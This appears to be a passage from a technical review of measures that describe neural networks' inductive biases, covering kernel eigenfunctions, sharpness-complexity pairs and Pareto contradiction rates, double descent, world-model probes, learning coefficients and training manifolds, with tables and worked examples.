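How much this matters depends on the task. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks with their initial tangent kernels. On staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower with more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two did about equally well up to about 10,000 examples. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, found a similar divide. In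 their model, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent for how fast error falls with training time on hard tasks, meaning those whose target has an infinite norm under the initial kernel, but leaves it unchanged on easier tasks.

The initial kernel can remain informative even when a network learns features. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* that on natural images, the eigenfunctions of many common kernels are close to a standard family of polynomials. The eigenvalues are higher for polynomials of low degree and for directions in which the images vary most. If the images have four times as much variance along one direction as along another, the eigenvalue of the linear polynomial is four times as large along the first direction as along the second, and that of the quadratic polynomial is 16 times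 as large.

Karkada and colleagues then trained feature-learning networks on one polynomial at a time. Training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the polynomial's predicted eigenvalue for a fixed kernel, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long to learn. The fixed-kernel theory therefore correctly predicted which polynomials would take longer, even though these networks don't satisfy its assumptions. Because each network learned a single target, these tests don't show what a network does when several patterns could explain the same data.

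Adding one more number for how far the kernel moved during training doesn't solve the problem, because a kernel can move just as far towards patterns that fit random labels as towards patterns that generalize. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes rescaling, a change in the kernel's overall size, from adaptation, a change in its direction. Göring and colleagues tested a measure that ignores overall size and compares the directions of the initial and final kernels. On CIFAR-10, it didn't distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on shuffled ones. On staircase functions it did at first, but the difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, which barely affected the test error.

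## Descriptions with several numbers

Fully describing a kernel's bias requires an eigenvalue and an eigenfunction for every pattern, far more than anyone could measure for a large network. A shorter list of numbers might be enough, and the simplest list to test has two, but researchers need a way to tell when a list is long enough.

### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored trained networks by sharpness (how fast the loss rises when the weights change) and a separate measure of complexity. The pairing comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which have one term for the training loss when noise is added to the weights and another for how far the trained weights are from a distribution chosen in advance.

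They used four measures of sharpness: the sum of the loss's curvatures and the largest curvature, each measured for tiny changes to the weights and for larger ones. All four scale the changes to the size of each weight. The four complexity measures were the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a "function norm". To compute the function norm, they ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, subtracted each input's average score from its class scores, and took the square root of the sum of the squared results. The function norm therefore depends on the weights only through the network's outputs.

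To test a pair of measures without choosing a formula that combines them, Cheng and colleagues count contradictions. If one network is lower than another on both measures, it should have the smaller generalization gap. The Pareto contradiction rate (PCR) is the share of such pairs in which it has the larger gap instead. Take four invented networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Generalization gap |
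|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.20 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

A is lower than the other three on both measures, and B and C are both lower than D on both. B and C can't be compared, because B is less sharp but more complex. Of the five comparable pairs, only the pair B and D contradicts the prediction, so the PCR is 20%. Measures unrelated to the gap would give about 50%.

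Cheng and colleagues trained networks in 12 settings, each with a different combination of dataset, architecture and optimiser. Within each setting, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept the 24 to 58 networks that reached a very low training loss. The table covers eight of these settings and uses the function norm and the average rise in loss when the noise in each weight is half the weight's size. R² is the share of the variation in the gap that a linear formula accounts for.

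| Network | R², sharpness alone | R², function norm alone | R², both | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18, no normalization | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, no normalization | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer, no normalization | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 12.8% |
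| WideResNet, no normalization | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 31.3% |

The first four rows are for CIFAR-10 and the rest are for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. In the four remaining settings, which used the AdamW optimiser on CIFAR-10, this pair's PCR was between 3.6% and 6.7%.

The size of the noise mattered much more than the choice between total and largest curvature. For ResNet-18 without normalization, with the parameter norm as the complexity measure, going from tiny to large noise cut the PCR from 49.5% to 3.4%. The choice of complexity measure mattered most when Cheng and colleagues pooled different architectures. In a pool of four, the PCR was 2.1% with the function norm and 29.9% with the parameter norm.

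These results are encouraging, but the PCR overstates the improvement over single measures because it excludes every pair on which the two measures disagree. For ResNet-18 without normalization, sharpness alone misorders 19.1% of all pairs, and the function norm alone misorders 16.2%. Together with the PCR of 1.5%, these figures imply that the two measures agree on only about two-thirds of the pairs. On the other third, the function norm is right about 54% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

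The gap in these experiments is also a difference in loss, not accuracy. If a network fits its training data, doubling its output scores keeps the training loss near zero and changes no predicted labels, but it roughly doubles the loss on test images that the network confidently gets wrong. It also doubles the function norm. The function norm may therefore succeed partly because it reflects overconfidence.

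### Merging the two into one formula

In the 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the PAC-Bayes bound and the worst-case sharpness bound each combined sharpness and a norm in a fixed formula. Their scores were modest, and removing the norm made little difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the formula may have lost information that the two numbers contain separately. In the invented example, B and C get the same score whether its two measures are added or multiplied, although their gaps differ.

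Their own regressions support a narrower version of this suggestion. A weighted sum is also a single number, and it accounts for 95% of the variation among the ordinary ResNet-18 networks, so merging loses little in that setting if the weights suit it. When they pooled eight combinations of architecture and optimiser on CIFAR-10, no weighted sum fit well, and the best had an R² of only 0.32. The PCR was still just 6.6%, and both numbers in the sum still carried information.

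Other differences between the studies could explain the better results. For example, Cheng and colleagues scaled the noise to each weight, while the merged measures from 2019 were computed without this scaling. Scoring the old formulas and the new pairs on the same networks would distinguish between these explanations.

WideResNet without normalization remained unexplained. The best of the 16 pairs of measures had a PCR of 27.7%, and the function norm alone misordered 29.1% of all network pairs. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether this setting needs better measurements or a third factor. Pooling networks from different groups can hide such a failure. The 47 networks in this setting were part of a pool of 223 from both datasets, where the function norm and large-scale sharpness had a PCR of only 2.7%. Pairs within the group of 47 make up about 4% of the pairs in that pool, and most of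 the rest compare networks from different groups.

### Double descent from two kinds of complexity

In the classical picture, test error falls and then rises as a model gets more parameters. In double descent, it falls a second time once the parameters outnumber the training examples. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that in three well-known examples outside deep learning, the second fall appears because the parameter count on the plot's horizontal axis combines two kinds of complexity.

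Their clearest example uses decision trees trained on 10,000 MNIST images. A single tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so the original experiment added leaves up to that limit, then began averaging several full-grown trees. Adding leaves while keeping the number of trees fixed made the error follow the classical curve or simply decline. Adding trees only lowered the error when the number of leaves was fixed. The second fall in error began where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. Gradient boosting, which adds trees that correct earlier ones, gave a similar result.

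In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Once there are more features than examples, many solutions fit, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest norm. Curth and colleagues prove that, with n examples, this is equivalent to compressing the features into n combinations without using the labels and then fitting n coefficients. Further features improve the combinations but don't add coefficients to fit. They produced curves with several peaks by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters.

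They then found a single number that removes the second fall. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, so one can define the effective number of parameters as

p = n × (average over new inputs of Σ sᵢ²)

where sᵢ is the weight on training label i. If a method averages the 10 nearest of 1,000 examples, each weight is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1 and p is 100. Averaging the nearest 100 gives p = 10. Plotted against p, the test errors in all three examples return to the classical U shape.

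A confusing curve can therefore indicate a second dimension of complexity or a badly chosen first one. Even so, p may not fully determine the error, since adding trees also lowered the error curve and made its rise less steep. Curth and colleagues did not test deep networks and left open whether the same explanation applies to them.

### Preferences between features

Researchers can measure which features a network relies on when they conflict, instead of measuring complexity. For example, an image might have the outline of a teapot and the texture of a zebra. The share of such images that the network labels by outline measures its bias toward shape over texture. Each pair of features gives one such number, so ten features give 45 numbers.

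If the preferences follow a ranking, far fewer than 45 numbers can describe them. But a network could prefer texture to shape, shape to colour and colour to texture, in which case no ranking would reproduce its choices. Measuring all three pairs would reveal this.

A network's preference also depends on the training data. In Marty and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, more data could switch a network from colour to shape. Each entry in the profile is therefore a curve unless the researcher fixes the amount of data and how well each feature predicts the label. The profile also leaves out any feature that nobody tested.

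### Testing a model against a stated world model

The "inductive bias probe" in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests a hypothesis about a pretrained model's whole inductive bias, namely that the model generalizes as if it used a particular world model. A world model here is a rule that assigns each input a state. In one task, the input is a series of moves along a line of five positions, and the state is the final position. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2.

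The probe has three steps:

1. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 examples labelled this way.
2. Record its predictions on other inputs.
3. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels, and check how often the model gives two inputs the same prediction.

The first score, for respecting state, measures whether a model gives two inputs the same prediction whenever they share a state, as a model that uses the state should. The second, for distinguishing state, measures whether inputs with different states get different predictions often enough. On both scores, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary because a model that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish states at all.

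Vafa and colleagues also summarise the two scores as a ratio, the first score divided by one minus the second. Merging the scores can hide information, as an example from the board game Othello shows. The state is the board position, and the pretrained models had learned to predict moves from 20 million games. The last column gives the ratio for two architectures.

| Model | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Ratio |
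|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no pretraining | 0.228 | 0.990 | 22.8 |
| Recurrent network, pretrained | 0.632 | 0.797 | 3.1 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.708 | 0.843 | 4.5 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 | 1.9 |

The recurrent network without pretraining, which often gives different answers for the same board, has the highest ratio. Vafa and colleagues report that the ratio correlated strongly with how well models learned new tasks about the board, but a high ratio can come from a very low first score, as it does here.

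Pretraining made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards. Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained models tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves, which likely explains the result. Grouping boards this way is enough to predict the next move but not to answer other questions about the board.

They also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), but the probe detected little bias towards the masses, velocities and positions that determine the motion in Newton's theory. They then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force and fitted formulas to its predictions. The formulas differed across five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law.

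A low score shows that a model's bias is not towards the stated world model, but it doesn't identify what the bias is towards. To find out, a researcher has to propose another world model and test it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified three separate biases that the orbit model lacked. The first is spatial smoothness. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated random code, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Using fewer bins or continuous coordinates fixes this. The second is stability. Small errors in continuous predictions build up from step to step, and adding noise to the inputs during training reduces the build-up.

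The third is temporal locality. In Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions are enough to work out the next one if the time step is short. Transformers given a long history fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, while those limited to the recent past developed internal representations of force. Both methods predict orbits, so a score for orbit prediction might not distinguish them. The length of the history is also a different property from smoothness or stability. This task revealed three problems, but other tasks may need other biases.

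### Learning coefficients for parts of a network

A learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near a solution. It can also describe one part of a network or one kind of data. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) calculate it for a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, by holding all other weights fixed. They can also calculate it with another kind of text, such as computer code, in place of the training text.

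In a small two-layer transformer, heads that memorized common word sequences ended with higher coefficients than induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but measuring the coefficient on code as well distinguished them, because one head's was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues switched off each head in turn and found that this head mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

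Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values. The estimates hold the other weights fixed, so they leave out changes in one head that another could compensate for. The list of numbers also grows quickly, since measuring 16 heads on 10 kinds of text would give 160.

Related work shortens such lists by looking for coordinates that change together. It measures how each component responds when a particular piece of text becomes slightly more common in the training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calls these measurements a response profile. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most, to these responses in a small language model. The strongest combination seemed to reflect where words begin and end, and the second separated the attention heads involved in induction from the rest.

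Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the responses to work out which change in the data should produce a desired change in the coordinates. If making some text 1% more common lowers a coordinate by 0.3, then lowering it by 0.6 should take an increase of about 2%. With many coordinates, the calculation involves inverting a matrix of responses. By reweighting text this way, they sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters.

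Wang and Murfet also tested the method on a task with two rules for judging strings of brackets. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string "())(" passes the second but not the first. Both rules fitted all the training data. They adjusted the data to raise the learning coefficient of one rule's solution, and this changed how many networks learned each rule. This is better evidence than a correlation because they used the coordinates to plan a change and then observed its effect. The method assumes that gradient descent favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning, and the demonstrations used small models.

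### Training paths near a low-dimensional surface

Some researchers infer the number of coordinates from trained networks. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10 and saved about 150,000 snapshots. They described each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to every label for every training image, which takes 450,000 independent numbers. They then measured the distances between snapshots and looked for a few coordinates that would reproduce those distances.

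| Coordinates | Distances reproduced, training images | Distances reproduced, test images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 63% |
| 50 | 98% | 95% |

The percentages are "explained stress", which is close to explained variance but not the same. Architecture had the most influence on a network's path, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Networks with the same architecture also tended to make similar mistakes on test images.

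Three coordinates are few for such varied networks, but they describe training more than inductive bias. Nearly every network starts by giving all labels about equal probability and ends close to the correct training labels, and the first coordinate mainly tracks this progress. Inductive bias shows in the differences that remain between networks at the end. These can be small compared with how far a network moves during training, so a coordinate that adds little to the overall percentage may still matter. The coordinates also come from networks that are already trained.

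*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues from linear models that the small number of dimensions comes from the task, not from limited flexibility in the networks. If so, the same architecture could need more than three or fifty dimensions on a different task.

### What a useful list would need

The successes and failures so far suggest five requirements.

1. It states the inputs and tasks it is for. A kernel's eigenfunctions change with the data distribution, the function norm depends on the chosen set of inputs, and the dimensions that Mao and colleagues found may depend on the task.
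2. Its values don't change when one rescales the weights without changing the function. Cheng and colleagues consider this desirable but not essential, because the parameter norm did well for some networks trained with SGD and weight decay. It did much worse when they pooled architectures. Invariance is not enough on its own, though. The path norm also resists rescaling and had a PCR of 36.8% in the pool of four, with large-scale sharpness. If the aim is to predict accuracy, the coordinates should also stay the same when all the output scores double.
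3. Researchers can measure it before training or early on. Sharpness and the function norm describe a finished network, so they can't predict what training will find. The complexity of random networks and the ordered list of directions that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured are both available beforehand.
4. It works on tasks that played no part in choosing the coordinates. If 16 useless measures each had an independent 5% chance of looking good, the chance that at least one would look good is 56%. The pair in the table is unlikely to be such an accident, since it did well in most of the 12 settings, but its exact scores may still be flattering.
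5. It comes with a rule for when to stop adding coordinates.

One standard stopping rule, the Bayesian information criterion, compares the improvement in fit with a penalty for another coefficient. If errors follow a normal distribution and the n networks are independent, the better fit from an extra coordinate shortens the description by (n/2)·log₂(old unexplained share / new unexplained share) bits, while its coefficient adds ½·log₂ n bits. Specifying which of four candidate coordinates was chosen adds another 2 bits.

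In the regressions above, the rule determines whether to add sharpness to the function norm. For the 58 ResNet-18 networks without normalization, adding sharpness lowers the unexplained share from 0.28 to 0.15. This saves about 26 bits and requires 4.9, so sharpness is clearly worth adding. For the ordinary vision transformer, it saves about 3.6 bits but requires 4.8, so it isn't worth adding. The same is true for WideResNet without normalization, where it saves about 1.9 bits and also requires 4.8. The function norm explains little in that setting, so researchers need a different measure there.

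### Can enough numbers fit anything?

A regression will seem to describe any bias well if the list of numbers is long enough. With N networks, k columns of random numbers have an expected R² of k/(N − 1), so 15 random coordinates would account for about half of the variation among 30 networks, and 29 would account for all of it. Two would account for only about 7%, so the length of the list doesn't explain the R² of 0.95 for the 30 ordinary ResNet-18 networks.

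The PCR has the opposite weakness. As the list grows, fewer pairs of networks are comparable, meaning that one network is lower than the other on every coordinate. With k independent random coordinates, the chance that two networks are comparable is 2^(1−k), which is one half for two coordinates and 1 in 512 for ten. Thirty networks form 435 pairs, so with ten such coordinates the expected number of comparable pairs is less than one. A long list could then have a PCR of 0% because no comparable pairs were left to contradict it. Studies that use the PCR should therefore also report how many pairs were comparable.

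A long description can still be testable. The list of a kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions can be very long, but researchers can calculate it before seeing any labels and then use it to predict the error on targets that played no part in the calculation. If researchers instead adjust a list after seeing each result, no result can contradict it, however short it is.

Cheng and colleagues' 12 settings would allow a similar test for trained networks. Researchers could fix the coordinates and the formula using 11 settings, predict the gaps in the twelfth, and repeat this for each setting. An added coordinate that had only fitted accidents in the 11 settings would make the predictions worse.
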